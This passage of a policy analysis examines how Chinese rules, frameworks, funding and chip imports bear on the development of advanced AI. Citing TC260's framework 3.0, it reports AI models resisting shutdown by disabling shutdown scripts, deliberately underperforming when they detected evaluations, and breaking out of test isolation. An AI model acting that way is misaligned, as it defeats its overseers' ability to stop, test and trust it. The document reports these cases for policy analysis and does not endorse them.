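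Through these panels, officials can in effect block a project before anyone trains a model. But the list of projects that must go to the panels covers emotions, opinion and dangerous settings, so a company that trained a very capable model solely to speed up its own AI research could argue that its project was not on the list. Only the company's own committee or a service centre it had paid would then review the project. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* describes this kind of self-review as part of the system's core mechanism, but a committee of employees is unlikely to reject their employer's top priority.

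The effect of ethics review will depend heavily on supporting standards for risk assessment and review procedures, which two state institutes plan to write. If the standards cover deception or self-replication, the review could become a serious check on frontier research, but if they concentrate on bias and privacy, a laboratory could pass without anyone asking whether its model might escape.

### The Cybersecurity Law and AI agents

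The amended Cybersecurity Law has included a clause on AI since January 2026. In it the state promises to support basic research, algorithms, training data and computing power, and to improve ethical norms and risk monitoring. AI Safety in China concluded that the clause creates no new binding duties for developers. Regulators can cite the clause when they write more detailed rules, and so can officials who want to subsidise a data centre.

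Agents have had far more attention. In May 2026 the CAC, the planning agency (NDRC) and the industry ministry issued a policy document on agents, which Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates in full. The document calls for distinguishing decisions that only the user may make from those an agent may make with the user's permission and those it may make alone. Users keep the final say over all of them. In sensitive sectors, regulators are to decide where companies may use agents and can require filing, testing and product recalls. For office work and entertainment, the document relies mostly on companies assessing themselves.

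The document also calls for tools to detect, block and recover from an agent's improper behaviour, and lists "loss of operational control" among the security risks. But the first task it sets for developers is to keep improving general-purpose foundation models. The three agencies clearly wanted both more capable models and tighter control over their use.

More specific instructions followed:

- In July the standards committee TC260 published guidelines under which agents need a security assessment before anyone puts them into use, according to MLex's *China issues new guidelines on deployment, use of AI agents* (2026).
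- In November the industry ministry issued a notice on phones, tablets and wearable devices with built-in agents. Xinhua's *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026) reports that these devices will face risk assessments and more detailed testing before they can connect to telecoms networks. Upgrades to devices already in use will need an expert evaluation.

According to Geopolitechs, many American experts also worry about agents that get around limits or acquire resources for themselves, while many Chinese experts reply that such scenarios assume unlimited resources and permissions. In their view, people can impose computing quotas, spending limits and access controls, and can switch a system off. This view helps explain why the May document is mostly about permissions. By September, however, TC260 was citing cases of models that had disabled shutdown scripts and broken out of isolated test environments,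 the kinds of safeguard those Chinese experts were relying on.

### From a training run to a public launch

Suppose a company in Hangzhou decides in late 2026 to train a general-purpose model more capable than any it has built before. It would go through roughly these steps:

1. The company's ethics committee reviews the project. The model will eventually talk to millions of people, so the committee probably treats it as able to influence opinion and asks for an expert review. The panel has 30 days to reply.
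2. The company trains the model. It needs to document where the data came from, because it plans a public launch. No AI rule requires it to tell the state how much computing power it is using, and no test score would oblige it to stop.
3. Employees use the model internally, perhaps for months, to write code and run experiments. The Interim Measures do not apply to any of this.
4. Before the launch, the company tests the model against a technical document that TC260 published in 2024, on which a national standard has since built. Staff check at least 4,000 samples of the training data by hand, and at least 96 per cent must be acceptable. They draw on a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those it ought to answer.
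5. The company submits its results to the provincial office of the CAC, which runs tests of its own before the CAC in Beijing decides. The official term for this step is "filing" (*bei'an*, 备案), but the company cannot launch without getting through it, so it works as a licence.
6. After the launch, the company labels the model's output, deals with complaints and removes illegal content. If it breaks the rules, regulators can suspend the service.

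TC260's test questions cover 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination, stolen trade secrets and inaccurate answers, but not the risk that a model will escape control. In the same document, TC260 tells providers to be careful with AI that can deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for its use in making malware and biological or chemical weapons. But it sets no test or pass mark for these abilities. A model that reliably avoids discussing Tiananmen could therefore get a licence even if it were very good at designing viruses, unless someone chose to check for that.

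The licence has limited power because the CAC sees the model only after the company has trained it. Suspending a service takes the product away from the public, but it does not delete the model or stop the company from using it. Refusing a licence would hurt a company that needs paying customers, but would do much less to a laboratory that mainly wanted an AI to help build the next one.

It's less clear whether the Interim Measures cover open-weight models, because they regulate services and a file of model weights on a website isn't obviously a service. China introduced export controls on AI in October 2026, but AI Safety in China described them as "not the end of open weight". Z.ai held back the weights of its GLM-5.3 model because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. No published rule appears to have required the delay.

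### Three versions of the safety framework

The clearest official concern about loss of control appears in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which companies do not have to follow. TC260 has published a new version every September since 2024, under the CAC's guidance. *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), from the CAC's official account (网信中国), lists two institutes connected with the regulator among the drafters of the latest version, along with research bodies and companies.

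| Version | What it added on loss of control | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2024 | Future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control | No |
| 2.0, September 2025 | A sudden leap in intelligence might come first; preventing loss of control becomes a governing principle | No |
| 3.0, September 2026 | Models have reportedly resisted shutdown, hidden their abilities and broken into outside systems; AI shows signs of recursive self-improvement | No |

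Version 1.0 presented loss of control as a possibility that nobody could rule out. China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) mentions the passage about AI trying to seize control from humans, which was one item in a long list of risks. The framework was meant to "promote consensus and coordinated efforts on AI safety governance" among governments, companies and others, according to the official English text in SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024). It was addressed partly to foreigners, which may have made it easier to include a scenario so remote from the CAC's daily work.

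Version 2.0 moved the subject from the catalogue into the principles. It also added a risk-grading scheme, which the Carnegie Endowment thought might preview future standards.

The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes AI as already showing a "self-accelerating" tendency, in which models improve themselves recursively. It raises the question of whether people will be able to predict and control the speed and direction of this process. A boxed passage collects industry reports of models that edited or disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, deliberately performed worse when they detected an evaluation, or broke out of isolation and entered real systems to improve their test scores. According to the framework, such behaviour makes models harder to interrupt and their safety tests harder to trust.

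That conclusion is a problem for any rule that relies on testing, because a model that hides its abilities could pass the tests. TC260 published version 3.0 one day after Chen Yixin's essay, which left out loss of control, and two months before the *Qiushi* warning.

However, the drafters also called innovation and development the "first priority" (*di-yi yaowu*, 第一要务). They wanted regulators to leave room for mistakes by using sandboxes, which are supervised trials with limited risk. For catastrophic risk, they proposed research into norms that countries could agree on. They also listed foreign export controls on chips and software as an AI safety risk, which makes sense only because *anquan*, the word translated as "safety", also means "security".

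Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law said in CCTV's *人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that the framework is non-binding guidance, but that regulators can judge companies against it. So a cautious company would probably follow much of it. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* similarly called the framework a "toolbox" rather than hard law.

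Version 3.0 grades risk by where people use a system, how widely they use it and how intelligent it is. Existing rules depend on use and scale but not intelligence. If this advice became a binding standard that required stricter tests above a certain level of intelligence, that standard would be China's first rule to depend on capability.

The necessary testing is only partly in place. Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre said regular specialist testing was still lacking for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. CCTV's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) also quotes Li Yangchun, another official involved, who described a combination of self-assessment, third-party verification and spot checks by regulators.

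State-backed institutions have tests for more exotic dangers. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) covers strategic deception, self-replication and AI research that escapes control. According to AI Safety in China, a state-backed safety benchmark now includes frontier risks too. Regulators could plausibly require some of these tests, so their absence from the licensing process looks deliberate.

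A different assessment of the danger may explain it. According to AI Safety in China, one major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that AGI could escape control but ranked this a medium-to-low priority for governance because it seemed unlikely in the near term. An official who accepted that ranking would sensibly spend the testing budget on checking for fraud and hacking risks first.

### Company pledges and an association without powers

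In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed AI safety commitments through an industry alliance. They promised to maintain safety teams, test models by attacking them before release, and be more open about their safety work, but they did not name a capability at which they would stop.

Zhipu, now known as Z.ai, had gone further in May 2024 by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, alongside companies such as OpenAI and Google. Signatories promised to define the levels of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep it below those levels. This is the closest a Chinese company has come to a written limit on capability, but Zhipu sets its own thresholds and no Chinese regulator enforces the promise.

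The newest pledge, a self-discipline pact on AI agents, is more practical. Twenty organisations, including a state think tank, Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba, launched it in November 2026. Its subjects include trust between agents and the infrastructure that connects them, according to Science and Technology Daily's *智能体安全互联有了自律公约* (2026). These are useful things to agree on before one company's agents start making payments to another's, but they have little to do with whether either company should build AGI.

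The China AI Safety and Development Association is China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain, the United States and other countries. Chinese policy experts and scientists launched it with government support in February 2025, alongside the AI summit in Paris. The Wire China reports that the association proposed international cooperation to prevent "substantial AI risks" and to build up safety expertise worldwide. As a network of existing institutions, it is useful for research and international contact, but it has no authority to inspect laboratories or delay models.

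### The promised AI law

China still had no single national law on AI in November 2026, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). The State Council had been working towards one since mid-2023. In July 2026 the NDRC promised to speed up this work, according to ITHome's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026), and it repeated the promise on 3 November.

On the second occasion, Wang Ruomeng, an NDRC official, said the government would set safety standards and ethical norms for the whole life cycle of AI, regulate important uses, and regularly revise outdated rules. Developers and operators would have to manage risks better and disclose safety incidents and vulnerabilities. Wang also promised to reduce the burden on companies through transition periods, guidance and sandboxes for individual industries. In *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026), the news site Phoenix (凤凰网) described the plan as a safety valve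 that left plenty of room for innovation.

These standards could cover training, which is part of the life cycle but which existing rules mostly leave alone. Their effect would depend on the drafting. Many Chinese technical standards are voluntary, and a life-cycle standard might require only good record-keeping during training. The duty to disclose incidents could matter more. If it covered internal testing, officials would learn that a model had tried to escape before the company released the model. Existing rules on reporting cyber incidents might already cover a model that broke into another organisation's systems, but they are poorly suited to one that tried and failed.

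Legal scholars have suggested different designs:

- A group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences proposed a "negative list" of AI products and services. Anyone who wanted to develop or provide something on the list would need a permit, so this design could restrain training if the list included very capable models.
- A group at Nanjing University published a 13-page "basic law" in April 2026. It would ban certain uses, such as terrorism and large-scale unlawful surveillance, and impose extra duties on high-risk activities. It includes some capabilities among the risks, but they are abilities such as spreading content widely or mobilising society.

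None of these is certain to become law soon. Two articles in state media in April 2026 argued against a unified AI law because it would be too rigid for a technology that changes so quickly. The NDRC's promises suggest that the opponents lost the argument over whether to legislate, but they may still have influenced the law's contents, since Wang's plan for regular revisions addresses the same worry.

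### Making advanced AI acceptable, or preparing to restrain it

| Instrument | Limits capability? | Requires tests for dangerous capabilities? | Lets the state stop training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures, 2023 | No | No, mainly tests of content | No, but it can suspend a service |
| Labelling rules, 2025 | No | No | No |
| Cybersecurity Law clause on AI, 2026 | No | No | No |
| Ethics review measures, 2026 | No | Not specifically | Possibly, one project at a time |
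| Agent policy and device rules, 2026 | No | Tests of products and uses | No, but regulators can order recalls in some sectors |
| Safety Framework 3.0, 2026 | No | No, it is only advice | No |
| Company pledges | Only through Zhipu's own thresholds | Voluntary tests | No |
| Planned AI law | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |

These rules fit a government that wants advanced AI and is trying to make it acceptable to the Party and the public. Censorship tests make chatbots safe for the regime, while labels and child protection make them more acceptable to the public. A licensed company can sell its model to hundreds of millions of people with some confidence that officials will not suddenly ban it. Geopolitechs describes the official attitude as "deploy first, govern along the way". Regulators have twice softened demanding drafts, and the government calls for better general-purpose models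 in its policy on agents.

The rules could also be an early form of restraint, because Chinese regulators tend to extend tools they already have. In 2022 they created a register for recommendation algorithms, and a year later they were using it for chatbots. *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (The News International, 2026) quotes Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment as saying that regulators shifted their focus this year from the content AI produces to the actions it takes. They could add tests for self-replication to the CAC's licensing process, or add very capable models to the list of projects that need expert ethics review. Neither step would require a new institution, so they could act much faster than a government starting from nothing.

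The existing texts support the first interpretation better. The second is mainly a forecast, and it assumes that officials will want to use these tools in a new way. In May 2026 Matt Sheehan told ChinaTalk (*Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*) that Beijing had opened AI safety for discussion but was still undecided about it. That is consistent with a safety framework that discusses recursive self-improvement but a licensing process that doesn't test for it.

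The Party can also stop a company without an AI rule, as when regulators halted the stock-market listing of Jack Ma's Ant Group. The leadership could probably end a training run with a phone call. Leia Wang doubts, however, that either Beijing or Washington is ready for a real loss of control over AI. To intervene in time, officials in Beijing would have to know what was happening inside the laboratory, but under current rules they get their closest look at a model only when its developer is ready to launch it.

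## Where the state puts its money: AI Plus, research institutes and chips

China's rules leave laboratories largely free to train what they like, so state spending is a better guide to what the government wants them to build. The largest programme, AI Plus, aims to get people and companies to use AI. Smaller sums go to research explicitly about general AI. Meanwhile, Beijing has kept Chinese companies from buying most of the foreign chips that would help them train better models.

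### What AI Plus counts

The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) launched the programme and covers six fields: science and technology, industry, consumer goods and services, public welfare (including jobs, schools and health care), government, and international cooperation. Its main targets are for new smart devices and AI agents to reach a "penetration rate" of over 70 per cent by 2027 and over 90 per cent by 2030. It also aims for a fully "smart society" by 2035, but sets no numerical target for this.

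Smart devices include connected cars, robots, home appliances, wearables, and phones and computers with AI built in. The State Council did not specify whether the percentages refer to people, households, companies or devices in use, so it will be hard to tell when China has met them. The percentages also do not measure ability, so a family with an AI phone it barely uses may count as much as a company whose agents handle all its customs paperwork. The Chongqing Municipal Government has nevertheless copied the 90 per cent figure into its own five-year plan.

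Official reports describe rapid progress. According to the NDRC, AI had reached more than 80 per cent of China's key industries by November 2026. Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026) reported that the country also had over 30 national pilot bases, where companies can try out AI before paying for it in full. In December the People's Daily put the number of generative AI users above 700 million, more than half the population, and the value of the core AI industry at over 750 billion yuan for the first half of 2026. The 2017 national plan set a target of 1 trillion yuan for 2030, which China will reach years early if officials still measure the industry the same way.

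The 80 per cent figure covers key industries, whereas AI Plus's 2027 target is for devices and agents, so the figure does not show that the programme has already beaten its target. Nor does it measure how much work AI does in each industry. The newspaper's examples are mostly specialised systems. One agent in Shanghai plans how to manufacture turbine blades, more than 50 driverless trucks work at a lithium mine in the Kunlun mountains, and underwater robots look for cracks in the foundations of a solar farm.

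The State Council told officials to support AI with more public funding, long-term investment and government purchasing, but it set no overall budget. Much of the support is indirect. Paul Triolo wrote in DigiChina's forum that small and medium technology firms had 3.63 trillion yuan in loans by the end of 2025, and that some large banks aimed to increase lending to innovative companies by about 30 per cent. Charles Sun added that energy subsidies had reportedly halved power costs for some data centres using Chinese chips. The state's investment funds also favour hardware. Its third semiconductor fund, created in 2024, has registered capital of 344 billion yuan, while a national AI fund set up in January 2025 has about 60 billion.

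### Whether factories need more general models

AI Plus could push China towards AGI even though it is about applying AI in places like factories and hospitals. It covers so many jobs that adapting one versatile model may be cheaper than building thousands of narrow ones. Some of these jobs are also unpredictable. Disaster relief is among the NDRC's first priorities, and a rescue robot that can handle only the situations in its training data would be of little use after an earthquake. The hardest goal is in science, where the State Council wants AI to speed up major discoveries "from zero to one". An AI system that could do this in many disciplines would come close to meeting most definitions of AGI.

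The State Council seems to have understood that applications depend on better models. It asked for basic theory, new model architectures, several technical routes, better performance on complex tasks, and breakthroughs in very large computing clusters.

But much of the economic value may come from more specialised systems. A model that inspects welds has to be fast, cheap and reliable, and broad knowledge of law or poetry will not help it. The policy on AI in manufacturing that CSET translated calls for "three to five" general-purpose models in deep use across the sector, and for specialised models covering every branch of it. Chinese companies already offer at least that many general models. Manufacturers also face obstacles that have little to do with how intelligent a model is. At a pilot base in Jinan, engineers are trying to fix industrial software that is difficult to upgrade, awkward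 to use and poorly suited to real factories. A more general model might help adapt the software to factories, but it would not replace an old machine or clean up a company's records.

The economist Zhu Keli told the Economic Information Daily in November that the previous stage had been more about prototypes, pilot projects and contests between large models, and that the current Five-Year Plan was the time to deploy AI on a large scale. Zhu seems to think today's models are good enough for now.

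AI Plus therefore creates demand for better general models but sets no deadline for AGI. Agents probably matter more to this demand than phones, because companies will pay for agents that can work longer without help. Developers will make their models more general to win that business, even if no official is thinking about AGI.

Matt Sheehan's account of the leadership fits this well. He told Thompson that Xi sees AI as "an across-the-board enabler of a huge number of industries", and that it is now by far the technology China's leaders care about most. He said people in the United States judge each new result by whether AGI is getting closer, while China's leaders consider the evidence "without the conclusion in mind". If Sheehan is right, China's leaders have no settled opinion about AGI, so their view could change more easily than if they had rejected it, and AI Plus will give them many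 chances to see how general the models are becoming.

### Public support for general AI by name

The clearest case of the state paying for AGI research is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI). The city of Beijing and the ministries of science and education backed its founding in 2020, and Peking and Tsinghua universities are its partners. Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation reports that its task is basic research on "general intelligent agents" with the core cognitive abilities of humans, but he gives no budget. Hannas, Chang and colleagues argued in *China's Advanced AI Research* (2022) that the Chinese phrase in the institute's name does not have to mean human-level intelligence, but BIGAI's stated task uses human abilities as the benchmark.

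The institute's director, Song-Chun Zhu, also sits on China's national political advisory body. In October 2026 he hosted a People's Daily programme about AI Plus (People's Daily Online, *'AI Plus' shapes a new form of intelligent economy*, 2026). The Party's newspaper is unlikely to have chosen the head of an AGI institute to present the government's economic policy if leaders considered his research a threat.

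Beijing's city government gave the most detailed account of what public support for general AI involves. Its measures of May 2023 and a companion plan, which Heide summarises, offered four kinds of help:

- **Computing power.** The city planned a partnership between Alibaba's cloud business and the Beijing Supercomputing Cloud Center to pool and subsidise computing for teams building large models. It called the need "urgent" and hoped to borrow capacity from neighbouring Tianjin and Hebei.
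- **Data.** Nine founding partners, including the city's big data centre, would help to supply training data. The city also wanted a trading platform for data and a way to crowdsource labelling.
- **Algorithms.** Research institutes would get support for work on reasoning, agents and alternatives to the dominant methods.
- **Evaluation and alignment.** Non-profit organisations would develop tests for models, and researchers would study "intent alignment" (人类意图对齐), or how to get a model to do what people mean.

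City officials thus treated control as a research problem to work on alongside general AI, whereas the controllability argument implies that they should have seen it as a reason not to start.

Elsewhere, support for general AI can look like ordinary competition between provinces for technology companies. Anhui, which had a three-year plan for general AI, co-hosted a national contest in the city of Wuhu that drew more than 300 teams. Winners could get financing, publicity and, in some cases, subsidies worth millions of dollars if they brought their projects to the province. Such incentives make more sense as regional development than as a way to win a race to AGI. Inner Mongolia attracted over 120 companies to a similar contest in Ulanqab, a city known for its data centres. Shanghai's programme of April 2025 was closer to a research agenda, covering embodied, scientific, spatial, group and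 brain-inspired intelligence.

### Wuhan's simulated society

The Wuhan project that CSET studied is more ambitious and has two parts. In May 2021 the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, Huawei and a local development zone announced a general AI platform to bring AI into the city's industries. In November 2022 a new institute led by Peking University, with Zhu as chief scientist, was founded to build a "social simulator", a virtual society of millions of people on which officials can test policies before introducing them. Its developers had a first version by October 2024.

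Both parts are based on the idea that an AI will become more general by interacting with the world, or a close simulation of it, instead of only absorbing text. CSET calls Wuhan a test bed for this approach and expects its backers to extend it to the rest of China. The central government has shown some interest too. In January 2025 the National Natural Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's basic research, included this kind of simulation in its guide for AGI research.

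The platform's official aim was "autonomously controllable AGI". The Chinese phrase, *zizhu kekong*, refers to independence from foreign suppliers, so it does not show that anyone in Wuhan was worried about losing control of AI. The developers did plan to control the AI's behaviour by giving it a set of values at the start, partly to protect the Party's priorities, and then letting it explore. Zhu said that the simulator could help officials run megacities, for example by monitoring the movement of people. Wuhan is therefore backing research towards AGI partly because it expects the results to strengthen the state's control over society. That expectation may be overconfident, but it is the opposite of the attitude we would expect if the controllability argument were right.

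The project's computing power is modest. In September 2024 the centre that hosts its main model had a capacity of 400 petaflops (a petaflop is 1,000 trillion calculations per second). One Nvidia H200 chip can perform nearly a petaflop at the precision commonly used for training. If the centre's operators measure capacity the same way, the centre had about as much power as 400 of these chips. For the whole city, CSET cites a projection of 30,000 petaflops in 2025, which it says is the highest concentration of any Chinese city.

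CSET answers that embodied AI may need less computing than large language models. BIGAI's slogan is "small data, big tasks". This could be right, in which case spending on chips would be a poor measure of China's progress. But much of CSET's evidence comes from the institutes' and the city's own announcements, and ambitious goals help attract grants in any country.

### How far China is behind on computing power

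The Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* says that the United States has ten times as much computing power as China and that its advantage is growing. Companies such as Google and Microsoft are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, a boom with no Chinese equivalent.

China's chip industry cannot close the gap with the West soon. *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, US Senate testimony by the historian Chris Miller (2025), cited median estimates that China would be able to make less than 5 per cent as many advanced chips as the West in 2026 and 2027. Miller also noted that leading Chinese companies were training models in data centres abroad because they could not get enough chips at home. Spending inside China therefore understates what Chinese companies devote to AI.

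They also spend heavily on the chips they are allowed to buy. One example is Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a weaker graphics card that US export rules permit. According to an October 2026 report by Reuters, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance had between them placed orders for over 3 million of these cards, which would cost more than $35 billion at list price. By comparison, one of the new public computing centres that the People's Daily praised in December opened in Wuxi with 2,000 chips.

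China also uses some of its computing power inefficiently. In DigiChina's forum, Kendra Schaefer cited a "cloud utilization rate" of about 28 per cent in China, against roughly 60 per cent in the United States. The gap reflects the fact that state companies and agencies tend to run their computing on their own premises instead of renting it from cloud providers. Their small data centres compete for scarce AI chips and cannot allocate them as efficiently as large cloud companies can. But China has an advantage in electricity. Miller mentioned analyses suggesting that it could have 400 gigawatts of spare generating capacity by 2030, enough to meet AI demand without straining the grid.

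These comparisons are mainly between companies. Private money funds the American boom, so it is much better evidence of what American executives and investors believe than of what the US government believes. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* attributes much of the boom to a belief that the first country to reach AGI will gain a decisive advantage. Judged by its own spending on AGI, the US government might also seem to have little interest in it.

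### Nvidia's H200 and the Chinese import licence

Decisions about imports are better evidence of what Beijing wants, because the state makes them. No Chinese chip can match Nvidia's H200 for training models, although Nvidia has newer chips. In December 2025 Donald Trump announced that the United States would license H200 sales to China. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) lists the conditions: exports to China could not exceed half of what American customers bought, sellers had to screen out military users, and Washington would take 25 per cent of the price.

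By May 2026 the United States had approved ten Chinese buyers, but Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, found negligible deliveries in July. Chinese officials then relented slightly, telling companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total. Beijing wanted companies to prioritize Chinese chips for inference, the everyday running of finished models. Analysts quoted by Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, said the government wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" and was still set on self-sufficiency.

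The first H200 chips went to ByteDance and Tencent in August, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Each company's American licence is thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, most of which must stay outside mainland China. By November, several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each. About 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's approval of large-scale imports, according to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (Reuters, via AsiaOne, 2026).

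The companies plainly wanted more. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost over 6 million yuan on the mainland's unofficial market, about three times the price a year earlier. Washington does not seem to have been the main obstacle by then. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that the official in charge of export licensing had been pressing his staff to approve sales faster.

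Beijing's decision to reserve the chips for training suggests that it wants more capable models. If it cared only about AI Plus, it would want good chips for serving hundreds of millions of users, and if it feared more capable models, it would keep the chips away from training above all. A more mundane explanation is that Chinese chips handle inference better than training, so officials sent the foreign ones where they were hardest to replace. Even so, Beijing made an exception to self-reliance, one of its most important policies, to help companies train better models. But the exception was small. Kyle Chan argued in May that a government racing to AGI would have bought all the H200s it could, and his argument still holds after the change of policy because most of the chips are still in Hong Kong.

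### What low spending says about belief

If computing power matters as much as Miller says, leaders who were convinced that AGI was coming would spend far more on it than China does. They would gather chips into a few giant clusters and buy foreign ones while they could, even if that hurt Huawei's sales. China has done none of this on a large scale, which suggests that its leaders are not convinced.

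American export controls limit what China can buy, because they cover Nvidia's best chips and the equipment for making them. Schaefer wrote that Chinese chipmaking had become an engineering problem that the state could do little more to speed up, and that planners were therefore concentrating on better use of existing chips. These constraints explain much of the gap in computing power, but not the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong.

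Self-reliance explains those better. A speaker on ChinaTalk's *Trump to Sell H200s to China* said that Beijing would restrict imports to protect demand for domestic chips. If companies could buy all the H200s they wanted, Huawei would lose customers and the revenue and experience it needs to improve. Washington could then cut off supplies again. A leader who believed in AGI could reasonably prefer a secure chip industry in ten years to a large delivery now, unless AGI was going to arrive first.

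That condition matters because anyone who makes this reply or appeals to a longer horizon concedes part of the argument. Someone who expects AGI in 2040 should invest in chip factories, power stations and scientists, as China is doing, while someone who expects it in 2028 should take the chips. China's spending is therefore better evidence of when its leaders expect AGI than of whether they expect it.

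Leaders might also doubt, as Chan thinks they do, that reaching AGI first would bring a lasting advantage. The Asia Society paper notes that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years, and argues that competitors would copy AGI too. It estimates that Chinese models had come within two or three months of the best American ones. On that view, China can let American companies pay for the expensive discoveries and follow soon after. This plan would fail if AI systems improved themselves so quickly that even a short lead became permanent.

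Spending is also a weak measure of belief in AGI because a government can want many chips without believing in it. Miller, for example, told the Senate that he was sceptical of an "AGI threshold", a sudden leap in technology, and expected AI to change the world through many applications over many years. He still considered computing power critical and wanted the United States to keep its lead. Higher Chinese spending would therefore not have proved that Beijing believed in AGI. Beijing's refusal of available chips is stronger evidence than the size of any budget, because it turned down chips that would have been useful whether or not it believed in AGI.

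Beijing's reluctance over the H200 is still not evidence that it fears losing control of AI. Marcus, in *Has the Chinese government figured out the fact that GPUs ≠ AGI?*, offers several other explanations: protecting Huawei, a sufficient supply from the black market, domestic copies, worries about hidden backdoors, and a suspicion that piling up chips is not the way to reach AGI. Soaring black-market prices count against the claim that supply there is sufficient. Fear of losing control is not on his list, and Beijing's handling of the chips can be explained without it.

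Fear of AGI does not reliably reduce spending on it. Several of the American executives spending the most on AGI have warned that it could be catastrophic, and they continue partly because they would rather build it themselves than leave it to somebody else. Chinese leaders who feared AGI might reason the same way. A decision to hold back would show in which spending they cut. They would refuse chips for training before chips for inference, and close or redirect institutes like BIGAI while continuing AI Plus. By late 2026, Beijing was instead licensing foreign chips specifically for training, and BIGAI's director was presenting AI Plus for the Party's newspaper.

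## What Chinese companies and scientists are aiming for, and how the state treats them

Chinese companies seeking Nvidia chips talk about AGI far more freely than the officials who decide how many they may have. By mid-2026, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax had all named AGI as a goal, and some of their founders had described what they expected to come after it.

### What the companies say they want

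On 24 September 2025 Eddie Wu (Wu Yongming), the chief executive of Alibaba, told the company's annual conference that AGI now looked inevitable but was only a beginning, and that the real goal was superintelligence. In *Alibaba Gets AGI-pilled*, Afra considered this the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously promoted the idea. Wu described three stages, in which AI first learns from what people have written, then works for them by using tools and writing code, and finally improves itself. He said the last stage would require raw data from the physical world, because AI mostly sees people's summaries of it. AI would also have to be able to retrain itself and upgrade its own design.

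Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, rarely speaks in public, so the best evidence of his recent views is a leaked transcript of a meeting with potential investors in May 2026. 姚 (2026) points out in *这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋”* that software transcribed and edited it without separating the speakers, and that nobody has published the recording. Feng (2026) reports in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak* that DeepSeek has not confirmed it. But an institution that invested in DeepSeek vouched for the transcript to 李 and 温 (2026), for *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, and Bloomberg reported similar remarks within two days of the meeting.

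Liang told the investors that DeepSeek worked only on the "main line" to AGI and that its products were by-products. He described progress as a staircase. The previous year's step was models that reason in writing before they answer, the current one was agents, and the next would be continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after its training has finished. He expected this to lead to a "singularity" (*qidian*, 奇点), when a model could do everything people can do, including developing its own successor. Elsewhere's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (2026), a separate collection of his remarks, adds that he wanted the next model to be useful first of all to DeepSeek's own developers, which he called the fastest way to AGI.

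Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), gave the most detailed plan in a letter to staff on 11 July 2026, which 36Kr published in *智谱创始人唐杰发布内部信*. Tang wrote that AGI must equal the sum of human intelligence, not one genius, and be capable of discoveries as original as relativity. He said Zhipu would concentrate for the next two years on four "engines": tasks that take weeks or months, large societies of agents, safety, and "Fully Self Training".

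Tang expects high-quality human data to run out soon, so Zhipu would build factories for synthetic data and set AI systems against one another to generate new knowledge. A system could also restructure its own code inside a secure sandbox, which would free its evolution from the physical limits of human engineers. This amounts to recursive self-improvement, a term Tang was using by November. He called it a critical path to AGI that would also create new risks for human oversight, according to Li (2026), in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI, but Z.ai founder warns of limits*.

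The evidence on other companies is thinner. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Thompson that Moonshot's stated goals were AGI and globalisation, and that other Chinese laboratories had talked on earnings calls about trying to achieve recursive self-improvement. Chorzempa called himself an outlier for thinking that Chinese firms took both ideas more seriously than most people believed.

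Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, has put more emphasis on size. On 21 November 2026 developers asked his team on Reddit why its models had about 700 billion parameters when rivals were moving towards 3 trillion or more. The team defended smaller models but said its next one would be much bigger and that it was investing heavily in large-scale reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), as Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Hunyuan AI Aims to Develop Bigger Next-Gen Models* also reports. A company can pursue larger models and more reinforcement learning whether or not it expects AI to design its own successors.

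### Belief and the share price

All these people had something to sell. Alibaba's shares jumped at the time of Wu's speech, in which he also reaffirmed plans to spend 380 billion yuan over three years on AI infrastructure. ChinaTalk's editor, introducing Afra's article, thought Wu seemed sincere, but that the market's response to Alibaba's growing cloud business and spending plans probably best explained the new rhetoric. Investors around the world were paying high prices for companies with a large stake in AI, which gave Alibaba a strong reason to present itself as one.

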